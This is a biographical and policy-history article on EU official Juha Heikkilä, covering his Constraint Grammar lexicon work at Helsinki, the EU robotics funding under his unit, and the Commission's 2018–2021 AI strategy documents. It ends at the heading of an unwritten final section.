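# Juha Heikkilä: A Career in European Robotics and AI Policy

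## Who he is, and his research in linguistics before 1998

Juha Heikkilä is a linguist who became an official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), and worked there mainly on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). He did research in computational linguistics at the University of Helsinki, took a doctorate at the University of Cambridge and joined the Commission in 1998. In its department for digital policy, now called DG CONNECT, he was a project officer, then became deputy head of the unit for robotics and AI in 2008 and its head in May 2014. He later became the Commission's Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, working on the international side of AI policy. He held that title in 2024, according to *AI Governance Day*, a report by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

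The Commission calls its departments directorates-general (DGs), each run by a director-general. A DG is divided into directorates, each led by a director, and a directorate is divided into units, the basic working groups, each led by a head of unit. The European AI Office, which the Commission launched in June 2024 as part of DG CONNECT, follows this structure. Lucilla Sioli is its director, according to *Lucilla SIOLI*, a biography from the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), an EU research partnership. A year after its launch, the office had six units, which data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists, and Saila Rinne headed the one for health and life sciences, according to IHI's *Saila Rinne* (2025). Project officers work within a unit and follow funded research projects and their evaluation. An adviser is a senior official outside this hierarchy who is responsible for a subject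 but does not run a unit.

### The biographies

Almost everything on public record about Heikkilä's career comes from short biographies published by conference organisers. One of the fullest is *Mr Juha Heikkilä* on EU Agenda, an events site that listed him as a speaker at a summit on AI and ethics in November 2016. PubAffairs Bruxelles, which organises policy debates, used nearly the same words. When Aarhus University announced him as a keynote speaker in 2018, it gave the age of a research programme as 13 years, where the 2016 text had "about 12 years". The version from the IIC, a forum for communications policy, gives the programme's start date, 2004, instead of its age, and Knowledge4Innovation's *Juha Heikkila* is a shortened version of the same biography. The sentence about Helsinki and Cambridge is almost identical in all five, except that "did a PhD" becomes "has a PhD".

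The five biographies match most likely because Heikkilä or his office supplied a single text and updated it from time to time, although none of the organisers says so. Together they are therefore little better as evidence than one biography. The text is probably reliable on the dates of his posts, which his colleagues could easily have corrected, but it contains only what he or his office thought an audience needed. Such pages also go out of date. *Juha Heikkilä*, a profile on the AI site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still has the heading "Head of Unit, Robotics", although the text below describes him as Adviser for Artificial Intelligence.

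The biographies say very little about the years before 1998. They mention "computational and corpus linguistic research" at Helsinki (corpus linguistics is the study of language through large collections of text) but name no project, publication or colleague from that time. Further detail has to come from the research literature, where he is harder to identify because his name is common in Finland. A Juha Heikkilä published on computational linguistics at the University of Helsinki in the first half of the 1990s. No source states outright that he is the later official, but the university, field and period all fit, so they are very likely the same person.

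### The SIMPR project

From 1989 to 1992, Heikkilä and three other members of Helsinki's Research Unit for Computational Linguistics, Fred Karlsson, Arto Anttila and Atro Voutilainen, took part in SIMPR (Structured Information Management: Processing and Retrieval). SIMPR was project 2083 of ESPRIT II, the second phase of the European Community's research programme for information technology. In his doctoral dissertation, *Three studies of grammar-based surface parsing of unrestricted English text* (1994), Voutilainen described their task as building a working parser for ordinary English text, mainly for use in information retrieval. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences.

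SIMPR as a whole dealt with searching very large collections of text, such as the technical documentation that publishers were starting to put on optical discs. The usual method was file inversion, which lists every word in a collection with the places where it occurs. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the SIMPR prototype first analysed the grammar of a text and extracted terms that reflected its meaning. A user then checked those terms, and the system stored them in an index for later searches. Other parts of the project included an expert system that sorted texts by subject and software that linked related passages automatically, somewhat like hypertext. *Structured information management using new techniques for processing text*, a paper from 1990, describes the plan for people to search the result with simple requests in natural language.

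The indexing depended on grammatical analysis from the Helsinki parser. A 1990 conference paper on using such analysis for text retrieval, which appears in CORDIS's *Structured Information Management*, lists both Dublin City University and the Helsinki unit. The project also gave Heikkilä early experience of European research funding from the recipient's side.

### How Constraint Grammar works

The four built their parser on Constraint Grammar, a method that Karlsson had proposed. Most common English words, taken alone, have several possible readings. "Round", for example, can be an adjective, a noun, a preposition, an adverb or a verb. The parser first looks up each word in a lexicon and attaches every reading it could have in any sentence. It then applies hand-written rules, called constraints, which add no readings and only remove those that the neighbouring words show to be wrong.

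Voutilainen's example is the sentence "That round table might collapse". The lexicon and the rules between them do the following:

| Word | Readings at the start | Reading at the end |
|---|---|---|
| that | 5 | determiner |
| round | 8 | adjective |
| table | 5 | noun |
| might | 2 | auxiliary verb |
| collapse | 5 | infinitive |

That is 25 readings for five words, and the sentence would have 2,000 analyses if every combination were possible. This sentence is unusually ambiguous. Kytö and Voutilainen reported in *Applying the Constraint Grammar Parser of English to the Helsinki Corpus* that the lexicon gives each word in ordinary text between 1.7 and 2.2 readings on average.

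"Round" has eight possible readings: adjective, noun, preposition, adverb, and a verb in the subjunctive, imperative, infinitive or present tense. Kytö and Voutilainen paraphrased one of the constraints that apply to such a word. It discards all finite verb readings if the previous word is unambiguously a determiner, a word like "the" or "this" that introduces a noun. A finite verb is one that can serve as the main verb of a full clause. Once other rules have identified "that" as a determiner, this constraint removes the subjunctive, imperative and present tense readings of "round". The infinitive is not finite, so it remains, along with the noun, preposition and adverb. Further constraints have to remove those four to leave only the adjective.

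Each constraint expresses, in negative form, a small part of a more general fact about English. The one just described follows from the structure of noun phrases, in which a determiner leads to a noun and only certain kinds of modifier may come between them. Voutilainen counted 23 such general statements behind his 1,100 constraints. He needed so many constraints because they could refer only to words and their tags. The parser worked out subjects, objects and clause boundaries at a later stage, so the constraints could express facts about them only indirectly.

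When the context did not show which reading of a word was correct, the parser left the word with two or more readings. After this stage, 93–97% of words had a single reading. A second set of rules, which Anttila wrote, then gave each word a function in the sentence, so that "table" in the example became the subject.

### Heikkilä's part in it

Heikkilä worked on the lexicon, ENGTWOL. Voutilainen wrote that he and Heikkilä had produced the lexicon and the description of word forms together, while he had written the disambiguation rules and Anttila the syntax. *Ambiguity resolution in a reductionistic parser* (Voutilainen and Tapanainen 1993) divides the credit the same way. The "TWOL" in the name stands for "two-level", after a model of word structure by the Helsinki linguist Kimmo Koskenniemi. In practice, ENGTWOL kept word stems in one list and prefixes and endings in smaller lists attached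 to it. A short companion paper by Tapanainen and Voutilainen, also titled *Ambiguity resolution in a reductionistic parser*, gives the lexicon's size as 55,000 entries. It later grew to about 84,000.

A lexicon of this kind also needs a set of labels, or tags, for what it records about each word, and Heikkilä's colleagues cited him for the ones in ENGTWOL. There were 139 tags. Some marked parts of speech, others marked number, case or mood, and others recorded how a verb behaves in a sentence, for instance whether it can take an object. The tags largely followed the reference grammar of English that Randolph Quirk and his co-authors published in 1985.

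Because the rules could only delete readings, they could not restore one that was missing from the lexicon, so the quality of ENGTWOL limited the quality of the whole parser. Kytö and Voutilainen reported that ENGTWOL recognised 95–99% of the words in running text, depending on the type of text. A separate module guessed the readings of the rest from their endings. With both in place, about 99.9% of words had the right reading among their alternatives before the parser applied the constraints.

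Voutilainen measured how many of those correct readings remained at the end. A parser that deletes nothing would score perfectly on this measure, so he compared the Helsinki system with another at the same level of remaining ambiguity, a statistical tagger that Carl de Marcken had described in 1990. A statistical tagger labels each word with its most likely part of speech, based on counts from text that people have already labelled. With an average of 1.04 readings left per word, the Helsinki system kept 99.8% of the correct readings and de Marcken's kept about 97.6%. Voutilainen concluded that his system made at most a tenth as many errors.

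The gap is smaller if every word must end up with exactly one reading, which is what many users of a tagger want. Under that condition, de Marcken's system kept the correct reading for about 96% of words. Voutilainen estimated that his own system would reach 98% or slightly more if it guessed blindly at the words it had left open. That is about half as many errors, which is still a good result but far from a tenth as many. He was also comparing a grammar he had written himself with another researcher's published figures, and he acknowledged that the two systems used different sets of tags.

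People outside the project also used the parser. The largest job was the Bank of English, which the Helsinki unit was annotating in 1994. The publisher HarperCollins and the COBUILD dictionary team in Birmingham had put together this collection of 200 million words. The parser processed about 400 words a second on a workstation of the period, so the whole collection would take about six days of computing.

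Voutilainen and Tapanainen built a second parser whose rules could refer to subjects and clauses from the beginning, but they kept the ENGTWOL lexicon unchanged. On a 1,400-word encyclopedia article, the older parser left 43 words ambiguous and the newer one left three, and neither made a mistake. The result somewhat overstates the newer parser's advantage, because Voutilainen and Tapanainen had consulted that article when writing some of its rules.

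Hand-built lexicons fit the language their makers had in mind, a weakness that better rules could not fix. Kytö and Voutilainen ran the parser on six histories written between 1500 and about 1700. ENGTWOL lacked 30% of the words in a text by Thomas More from the 1510s and 39% of those in Robert Fabyan's chronicle of 1516, but under 1% of those in Gilbert Burnet's history from around 1700. The missing forms had to be added partly by hand. Modern English raises a milder version of the same problem. In *Subcategorization acquisition*, a Cambridge thesis on how verbs combine with other words, Korhonen (2002) noted that large lexicons of such patterns were hard to build by hand because usage shifts between subject areas and over time.

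Most taggers of the early 1990s already relied on statistics. Over the next two decades, systems that learned from text, first statistical and then neural, replaced hand-written grammars for most tasks. Constraint Grammar stayed in use on a smaller scale, mainly for languages with too little annotated text to train such systems.

### Publications, Cambridge and the move to Brussels

Heikkilä is listed first on a paper about the English Constraint Grammar (ENGCG) parser, presented at a joint conference of two associations for computing in the humanities, held at Georgetown University in Washington from 16 to 19 June 1993. *ENGCG* (Heikkila and Voutilainen, 1993) describes the system as "an efficient and accurate parser for English texts".

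The main publication is *Constraint Grammar* (Karlsson, Voutilainen and colleagues, 1995), a book that the four SIMPR researchers edited together. Its table of contents lists Heikkilä as author or co-author of three of the nine chapters. He wrote chapter 3, "Compiling and testing the lexicon", with Voutilainen. He alone wrote chapter 4, on the lexicon and its feature system, and chapter 5, on solutions and problems in ENGTWOL. The three chapters total about 75 pages, compared with 120 for Voutilainen's chapter on the disambiguation rules.

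The biographies agree that he has a PhD in linguistics from Cambridge, but they give no other details. The Helsinki publications don't give the thesis's title, year or subject either, so it is unclear when he was in Cambridge and whether the thesis grew out of the work on ENGTWOL. The 1995 book is the last dated record of him as a researcher, and the next known date in his career is 1998, when he joined the Commission.

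## Funding robotics research, 1998 to 2017

Heikkilä joined the European Commission in 1998. The first job his biographies describe is in the unit for robotics and AI, which the Commission created in 2004. According to EU Agenda, he had spent "more than 11 years" in the unit by November 2016, so he joined it in 2005 at the latest. Neither his biographies nor any other source gives his post, department or subject for his earlier years at the Commission.

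As Heikkilä rose from project officer to head of the unit, the purpose of the unit's funding shifted. The early grants paid for open-ended research on how machines might perceive and learn. By 2014 the unit was funding research according to a plan drawn up with industry, and the main target was Europe's share of the world robot market.

### The unit and its heads

The unit changed its name and its place in the department several times:

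| Date | Unit | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | E5, Cognitive Systems and Robotics | Colette Maloney |
| January 2011 | E5, Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics | not known |
| April 2012 | A2, Robotics | Libor Král |
| July 2016 | A1, Robotics and AI | Juha Heikkilä |

Maloney, a physicist, ran the unit from 2004 to 2008 and built up its research programme, according to European Energy Forum's *About the speaker*. The unit was then part of a directorate that also covered digital libraries and cultural heritage. Tolmie's *FP7 ICT Work Programme Challenge 2* reproduces the text of the unit's call for proposals from that time. The call covered robots, interfaces that respond to speech and gesture, and machine translation, so the unit suited a computational linguist better than its name suggests.

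Heikkilä became deputy head in the year Maloney left. The earliest record of Král as head is a draft organisation chart from DG CNECT (2012), also called DG CONNECT. It is unclear whether he followed Maloney directly. The chart places the unit in Luxembourg, so Heikkilä probably worked there for at least part of this period. Král was still head in July 2013, ten months before Heikkilä replaced him.

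### How the money reached researchers

The unit's money came from the framework programmes, the EU's multi-year research budgets: FP6 (2002–2006), FP7 (2007–2013) and Horizon 2020 (2014–2020). For each programme, the Commission published work programmes that set out the topics it would fund and the budget for each. It then opened calls for proposals. Universities, institutes and companies applied in groups, and independent experts judged the applications. The Commission signed grant agreements with the winners. A project officer followed each project, and outside reviewers checked its progress.

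Under FP7, the process from application to grant took about 350 days on average, according to *EU-funded activities in robotics research and innovation* (2013), a talk by Král. Horizon 2020 was meant to cut that by 100 days, partly by dropping the negotiation that followed the evaluation. In *Robotics in the EU programme* (2016), Cécile Huet, by then Heikkilä's deputy, told French applicants that the proposal therefore had to be the final work plan, "not a sales brochure". Experts scored it on excellence, impact and implementation. Huet also listed some myths, including that applicants needed a partner from every corner of Europe.

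There was usually one call a year. It drew up to 200 proposals and led to about 20 new projects. Král gave these figures for the main FP7 calls:

| Year of evaluation | Budget (€ million) | Projects in robotics and cognitive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 96 | 17 |
| 2008 | 97 | 17 |
| 2009 | 73 | 19 |
| 2010 | 80 | 22 |
| 2011 | 73 | 16 |
| 2012 | 82 | 17 |
| 2013 | 90 | 20 |

The first two budgets were larger partly because they also covered work on interaction between people and machines. In 2007, ten of the 27 winning projects fell outside robotics and cognitive systems. From 2009, language-based interaction had its own budget, and funding for the calls settled near the €70–80 million a year that Heikkilä's biographies mention. Three joint calls with manufacturing research added eight robotics projects.

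The seven budgets in the table total €591 million. Král put the robotics portfolio at 120 projects and about €500 million, while Huet put it at over €550 million three years later. The difference probably comes from the last call, whose grants were still being negotiated when Král spoke.

Hans-Georg Stork, an official in the unit, described what the unit wanted from this funding in ERCIM News' *Intelligent and Cognitive Systems* (2011). He wrote that research on cognitive systems was open-ended, with no "final" results. Applicants still had to build their research around a practical scenario of their choice, such as surgery or search and rescue, and publish benchmarks where they could. He also wanted more robotics companies, most of them small, to take part.

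### RobotCub

RobotCub was among the first projects the unit funded. It started on 1 September 2004, ran for 65 months and received €8.5 million under FP6. The University of Genoa led 11 European partners, and three research centres in the United States and three in Japan advised them. The partners wanted to build a humanoid robot that would be available to any laboratory, and to use it to study how thinking develops.

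The RobotCub researchers held that a mind develops by acting on the world and learning to anticipate what will happen, as an infant does. Another school of cognitive science treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols, which in principle needs no body. To test their own theory on a machine, the RobotCub researchers needed a robot with a child's body.

The result was the iCub, a robot the size of a three- or four-year-old. It has 53 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. Of these, 41 are in the upper body because the researchers were most interested in how it would handle objects. By the end of the project it could crawl, sit up, coordinate its eyes and hands, and grasp light objects. New legs made walking mechanically possible, but the software to control them did not exist yet.

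About a quarter of the budget was for copies of the robot for other researchers. The partners delivered seven to institutions around the world and published the drawings and software under an open licence. They built two more for themselves because the reviewers had recommended it after the first year. The scientific half made less progress. In a draft of RobotCub's *Final Activity Report* (2010), the partners call the project a milestone but concede that much of the planned cognitive ability was still missing.

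Heikkilä worked in the unit for most of the RobotCub project, first as a project officer and then as deputy head. No source says he managed it.

### The partnership with industry

By the end of FP7, the unit had a large body of research but few products from it. Huet said that too few results became commercial applications and that companies knew too little about what the research could offer them. The Commission responded with a public-private partnership, an agreement to fund research according to a plan drawn up with companies and researchers.

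The other party to the agreement was euRobotics, an association that companies and research organisations founded under Belgian law in September 2012. That month it signed a memorandum of understanding with Neelie Kroes, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. The binding contract followed on 17 December 2013, when Král was probably still head of unit and Heikkilä his deputy. The public launch, under the name SPARC, took place at a trade fair in Munich on 3 June 2014, a few weeks after Heikkilä's promotion.

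The Commission pledged to invest up to €700 million over the seven years of Horizon 2020, and European industry was to invest €2.1 billion. The launch announcement, euRobotics' *€2.8 billion to strengthen EU lead in robotics* (2014), set a target of raising Europe's share of the world market from 35% to 42% by 2020 and predicted more than 240,000 new jobs. The Commission awarded its share as grants through ordinary calls for proposals. The industry share was what companies would spend on robotics themselves, so applicants could not draw on it. The €700 million did not cover all EU funding for robotics, since Kroes's office said other projects would get public funding outside the partnership, according to CNN Money's *Europe launches largest civilian robotics research program*.

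Industry influenced research funding through two documents. SPARC's strategic research agenda, *SRA2020*, sets out the general direction, and the Multi-Annual Roadmap gives the technical detail. Members of euRobotics worked on the roadmap in groups, each covering a technology or a market. The association used the roadmap to recommend topics to the Commission, which then wrote the work programmes. Members could influence the topics of the calls, but they had no part in choosing the winners and no advantage as applicants.

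Few proposals in 2014 and 2015 had dealt with dependability, a robot's ability to keep working safely when something goes wrong, so the 2017 work programme set money aside for it. The programme also paid for shared facilities to test whether robots can safely work beside people. The 2017 robotics calls were worth about €85 million, and open topics were very competitive. One, for major technical advances, drew 58 proposals and funded two.

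Robotics funding was concentrated in a few countries. In the first two Horizon 2020 calls, Germany received 27.6%, Italy 15.5% and the United Kingdom 13.1%.

### What the money achieved

The partnership spent its budget roughly on schedule. Robotics received €190 million in the first two years of Horizon 2020, second only to 5G among the EU's research partnerships, according to The Robot Report. The total reached €323 million for 71 projects by the 2017 call. One of the projects, AEROARMS, developed a drone that can press instruments against pipes and other structures to inspect them, and won the EU's Innovation Radar prize in 2017.

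It is much harder to tell whether industry met its commitment. euRobotics surveyed its members for its *SPARC Periodic Monitoring Report 2017* (2018), and 36 of 78 companies replied. Only 17 of those had EU-funded projects. Scaling up from the median company gave €97 million of private investment in 2017, and scaling up from the average gave €458 million. With a further €24 million that companies had put into the funded projects, the total comes to between €1.50 and €6 for each euro of the €80 million the EU spent. euRobotics took the middle, about €3.70, which is above the €3 that the contract implied. But the range is too wide to show that the target was met, and euRobotics said the sample was too small to be statistically significant. The survey also can't show how much of this money companies would have spent without SPARC.

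The figures for jobs are weaker still. Companies in the survey reported 14 new jobs from funded projects, which the association scaled up to 161. It estimated another 2,600 robotics jobs among its members, but a single company accounted for over 1,000 of the jobs behind that estimate. These numbers leave out the businesses that use robots, where most of the promised 240,000 jobs could have appeared, so they don't disprove the forecast, but they give it very little support. The association also found it difficult to compare market share with earlier years because the statistics had changed so much by 2017.

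Outside experts reviewed SPARC and similar partnerships in 2017, and their chair, Annunziato, presented the review in *Mid-term review of the contractual Public Private Partnerships (cPPPs) under Horizon 2020*. The involvement of small and medium-sized firms was among the issues they raised about SPARC. Small firms in the manufacturing partnership won more funding than the Horizon 2020 average, according to EFFRA's *Mid-Term Review* (2017), which that partnership's own association published. In robotics, small firms had success rates of only 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2015. euRobotics replied that official figures missed money that funded projects passed on to small firms, perhaps 20 to 30 per project. That is a fair point about the statistics, but euRobotics had backed this kind of funding precisely because small firms were staying away from ordinary projects.

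A later audit, the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024), covered EU funding for AI as a whole. The auditors observed that AI projects attracted about as much private co-financing as other Horizon 2020 projects but produced fewer patents than the programme overall. In its published replies, the European Commission (2024) said that most projects were at an early stage of research, where the EU pays all the costs. It argued that direct co-financing mattered little compared with industry's indirect investment. For robotics, the 2017 survey had failed to determine the size of that indirect investment. On patents, the Commission said it would collect data on what became of results after projects ended, which it had not done under Horizon 2020.

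### Heikkilä's case for robots

The best record of what Heikkilä said in these years is *Robotics in the European Commission*, a set of slides he presented with Björn Juretzki, a policy officer in his unit. The slides are undated but come from Heikkilä's first two years as head of the unit. They first argued that Europe "cannot compete on labour costs", so its factories need intelligent robots to stay competitive. They added that an ageing population would leave Europe with fewer workers.

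They were optimistic about jobs, though they called the evidence tentative. Their main evidence was a study for the Commission in which the Fraunhofer research organisation found that companies using robots were less likely to move production out of Europe. They also pointed out that industrialisation had created millions of jobs, and that the market for apps had grown from nothing to about $100 billion a year in seven years. They said workers would need retraining.

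The Fraunhofer finding is about where factories are, not how many people work in them, and a company can stay in Europe and still employ fewer people. The two historical examples show that new technology has created work before, but not that robots will. The argument was also the Commission's official line. At the launch of SPARC, Kroes had said that robots would help "create and keep jobs in Europe", as the European Commission's *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014) records.

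Heikkilä and Juretzki were more cautious about law and public opinion. They said the partnership would miss its market targets unless Europe also dealt with legal questions, such as who is liable when a self-driving car causes an accident, how to protect workers when robots work outside safety cages, and what happens to the data robots' sensors collect about people on the factory floor. They also showed results from Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey. About 70% of respondents thought robots take people's jobs, the same as in 2012, while the share with a positive view of robots had fallen from 70% to 64%, and 89% thought the technology needed careful management.

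The slides present these mostly as obstacles to selling robots and have no separate section on ethics. Heikkilä spoke at the AI and ethics summit in November 2016, but EU Agenda's page on him does not include what he said there.

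## Leading the unit during the first EU strategy for AI, 2018 to about 2021

Until 2018, Heikkilä's biographies describe the unit only as a funder of research. A biography from August 2018, for a conference session on AI and data ethics, adds the task of "developing and coordinating the Commission policy and activities" in AI, which his biography for a conference that February does not mention. The IIC biography mentions "activities" but not "policy", while the Knowledge4Innovation biography mentions both.

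His OECD profile makes the largest claim, that the unit was "instrumental" in developing the EU's 2018 AI strategy. It also lists the Coordinated Plan, the excellence half of the 2020 White Paper and work with the High-Level Expert Group on AI, and says he was setting up a new partnership with industry. Heikkilä or his office probably supplied this text, like the others. The Commission also issued the strategy, the plan and the White Paper in its own name, as collective documents.

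### The keynote in Vienna

On 16 February 2018, about ten weeks before the strategy came out, Heikkilä gave a keynote at Robophilosophy, a conference on the philosophy of social robots. He had half an hour, while most of the other keynote speakers had 75 minutes. According to the abstract in the University of Vienna's *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018), he planned to explain why the EU funds robotics and AI, how Europe compares internationally and what the Commission thought about AI at the time. The abstract gives no conclusions. *The EU Perspective on Robotics and AI* (Heikkilä, 2018), the published version, takes up one page of the proceedings.

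The Commission's position at the time is better documented. Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, had set it out two months earlier in *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth* (Viola, 2017). He argued that AI was still far from human-like intelligence, so rules for Hollywood-style AI would be too speculative. The Commission would first check whether existing laws on machinery and defective products were adequate. He opposed a tax on robots because it could reduce investment, and he preferred to retrain workers. He also admitted that the evidence on jobs was "less conclusive than it appears". A head of unit speaking for the Commission was unlikely to contradict his director-general, so Heikkilä probably said something similar.

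Two other keynote speakers that afternoon emphasised the risks more. Josef Weidenholzer, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, expected new service jobs to replace only some of the jobs lost in industry. He wanted civil law rules for robotics and asked whether a 40-hour week still made sense. Catelijne Muller spoke directly after Heikkilä. She had written an opinion on AI for the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups. The opinion listed 11 areas of concern, from safety and privacy to warfare and superintelligence, and she argued that society would get the benefits of AI only if it dealt with these concerns. A half-hour discussion followed Heikkilä's and Muller's talks, but the programme does not record what anyone said.

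### The strategy of April 2018

EU leaders asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI in October 2017. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway agreed to work together on AI. The Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) on 25 April. Its aims were to increase Europe's technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare for changes in work and education, and to provide an ethical and legal framework based on EU values.

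The strategy estimated public and private investment in AI research and development in the EU at €4–5 billion in 2017. It called for a total of at least €20 billion over the three years to the end of 2020, or about €7 billion a year. For the following decade it called for more than €20 billion a year, nearly triple that rate.

The Commission controlled little of this money. It planned to spend €1.5 billion of its own between 2018 and 2020, an increase of about 70%, and expected existing partnerships with industry to bring in another €2.5 billion. The remaining €16 billion or so had to come from national governments and from companies outside those partnerships. The starting figure was also a rough estimate. About 13% of the Commission's digital research budget had gone to AI since 2014, and the estimate assumed a similar share for governments and businesses.

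Parts of the strategy clearly draw on the unit's work. It presents robotics funding since 2004 as the groundwork for European AI, and states that this funding had "significantly contributed to Europe's leadership in robotics". The 2017 industry survey was too weak to support that claim. The strategy also defines AI in a way that fits robots well, as systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve goals, either as pure software or inside a machine.

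Most measures under the first aim were of a kind the unit already knew how to run. They included networks of research centres and shared sites for testing AI in healthcare, transport, infrastructure inspection, farming and manufacturing. They also included an "AI-on-demand platform", which the Commission described as a single access point to data, computing power, tools and algorithms. In the 2021 slides *Robotics in the European AI Strategy*, Heikkilä's former deputy, Huet, matched the platform and the research centres to particular Horizon 2020 calls. This makes it plausible that the unit was important to the chapter on investment, but there is no comparable evidence for the chapters on jobs and law.

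Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported that the technology industry, employers and trade unions received the strategy relatively well.

### The expert group and its guidelines

The strategy promised ethics guidelines for AI, and in June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI to write them and to advise on policy and investment. CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was a member of the group, reports in *EU ethics guidelines published* that the 52 members came from technology companies, universities and non-governmental organisations.

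The High-Level Expert Group on AI first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. Pekka Ala-Pietilä became chair, and the group formed one working group for each of its two tasks, according to *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* by Sioli, then the director above Heikkilä's unit. The unit's name is at the top of the agenda, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), so the unit probably organised the meeting. Khalil Rouhana, the deputy director-general, chaired the opening session. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list David Bisset as rapporteur, apparently the same David Bisset who was executive director of euRobotics, the unit's partner in SPARC.

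The group presented a draft in December 2018 and received over 500 comments on it. The final guidelines of April 2019 set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- people keep control of AI systems and can oversee them
- the systems are safe and technically reliable
- they respect privacy and manage data properly
- people can find out how they work
- they treat different groups of people fairly
- they benefit society and the environment
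- someone is answerable for what they do

A list of questions helped organisations check their systems against each requirement. The group's second document made 33 recommendations on policy and investment.

The expert group, not Heikkilä, wrote the guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group as independent, and the OECD profile describes his unit only as "engaging with" it.

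### The Coordinated Plan

Most public money for AI in Europe is national, so the strategy depended on the member states. The Commission drew up the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence with them and published it on 7 December 2018. By then every member state had signed the declaration of cooperation. The Commission wanted Europe to become the world's leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI".

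The plan kept the target of €20 billion by 2020 and €20 billion a year after that. For the next EU budget, from 2021 to 2027, the Commission proposed at least €7 billion for AI, according to the trade news site RCR Wireless. At about the same time, it awarded €66 million to robotics projects under Horizon 2020, with nearly half to go directly to companies.

The plan also called for a new partnership with industry, which would build on SPARC and a similar partnership for big data. This part of the plan was the closest to the work of Heikkilä's unit.

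### A partnership for AI, data and robotics

The two industry associations behind the existing partnerships, euRobotics and the Big Data Value Association (BDVA), signed a memorandum of understanding in December 2018. Their *Joint Vision Paper for an Artificial Intelligence Public Private Partnership (AI PPP)* (2019) followed three months later. The associations argued that AI would be most valuable where it combined robotics companies' knowledge of building machines that act in the physical world with data companies' ability to draw conclusions from large amounts of information, for example in factories whose machines learn from shared data.

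The paper described the new partnership as "industry-driven", but research organisations made up 62% of the members of euRobotics and half of those of BDVA. It also said that SPARC had attracted €3.60 of private money for every public euro in 2017. That figure came from the 2017 survey, and the paper did not mention how uncertain it was.

In June 2019 the associations presented a draft research agenda in Brussels, and Heikkilä took part in the closing panel. His remarks there are his clearest public statements from these years. "It's not robotics vs AI", he said, calling them "two sides of the same coin", with robotics as the physical form of AI. He urged the two communities to join forces. Robohub's *Joining forces to boost AI adoption in Europe* (2019) also reports him saying that Europe was doing things differently, in a way "that takes the citizen into account". euRobotics published largely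 the same text under the same title, so its version does not independently confirm the quotations.

The first point was partly an appeal to roboticists, who were about to share a partnership that had been theirs alone. Huet made the same appeal in 2021, when she told them not to "work in silos" and to make sure robotics was well represented in the new association.

Some panellists resisted the second point, including one from Heikkilä's own department. Federico Milani, deputy head of its unit for data policy, agreed that the focus on citizens was important. But he said companies in China and the United States had plenty of data, while in Europe the data either did not exist or people were too worried to share it. Hubert Tardieu of the technology company Atos said there would be no progress in AI unless researchers and start-ups could get data. Henk-Jan Vink of the Dutch research organisation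 TNO thought that measuring the benefits of AI might matter more than making it explainable. Reports of the event do not include a reply from Heikkilä. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission had tried to address the data problem with a support centre for data sharing and new guidance for companies, so it already accepted much of Milani's point.

The partnership was running under an association called Adra by the time of Huet's 2021 slides, when she was acting head of the unit. The OECD profile says only that Heikkilä "was setting up" the partnership, so he seems to have done much of the preparation but left before or around its launch.

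### The White Paper and the question of credit

In February 2020, the European Commission published its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, which set out what the Commission was considering before it proposed a law. The first half, the "ecosystem of excellence", covered research, investment and the use of AI, including a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems and measures to improve access to data and computing power. The second half, the "ecosystem of trust", proposed rules for AI proportionate to its risks and led to the AI Act.

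Heikkilä's profile claims a part only in the first half. Another unit in the same directorate, A2, claims the whole paper, along with some of the other work. Its head from 16 January 2020 was Kilian Gross, a lawyer by background, and his biographies are as likely as Heikkilä's to favour their subject. They compare as follows:

| Work | Heikkilä's unit, A1 | Gross's unit, A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, April 2018 | "instrumental" | no claim |
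| Coordinated Plan, December 2018 | "instrumental" | "developed" it, and updated it in 2021 |
| White Paper, February 2020 | "instrumental" in the excellence half | drafted it |
| AI Act proposal, April 2021 | no claim | drafted it |

The claim that A2 developed the Coordinated Plan comes from *Kilian Gross*, a page by the American think tank ITIF. The claim is credible because the 2018 strategy placed the talks with member states in an existing forum on digitising industry, and A2 was responsible for the Commission's policy on that subject. Heikkilä's unit could still have written the parts on research and the new partnership.

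The OECD's *Kilian Gross* and *CV of Kilian Gross*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, both name A2 as the drafter of the White Paper. Gross had been in the post for only about a month when the paper appeared, so much of the drafting must have happened before he arrived. The most likely explanation for the overlap is that A2 put the paper together and A1 contributed to the excellence half.

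The evidence on regulation is much clearer. MedTech Europe, a medical technology trade association, addressed its response to the 2020 consultation on AI legislation to A2. According to *Kilian Gross*, published by EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for brain science, Gross and his team drafted the AI Act proposal and followed the negotiations until the Act was adopted.

Heikkilä's unit had a smaller part in preparing the law. The Commission hired outside researchers to estimate what the new rules would cost companies. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) also analysed 408 position papers on the White Paper and compared AI policy in other countries. The contact for the study was Martin Ulbrich, an official in A1. The Commission's own impact assessment traces the preparation of the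 law back to the expert group of 2018, whose first meeting A1 had probably organised. Neither link shows that Heikkilä helped to write the AI Act, and no biography of him says he did.

The two units' names show how the work had shifted. In 2018, his unit was responsible for "developing and coordinating" AI policy. By 2021, A2 was called "Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination", and A1 had become "Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Excellence".

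## Adviser on international AI policy, from about 2021 to 2026

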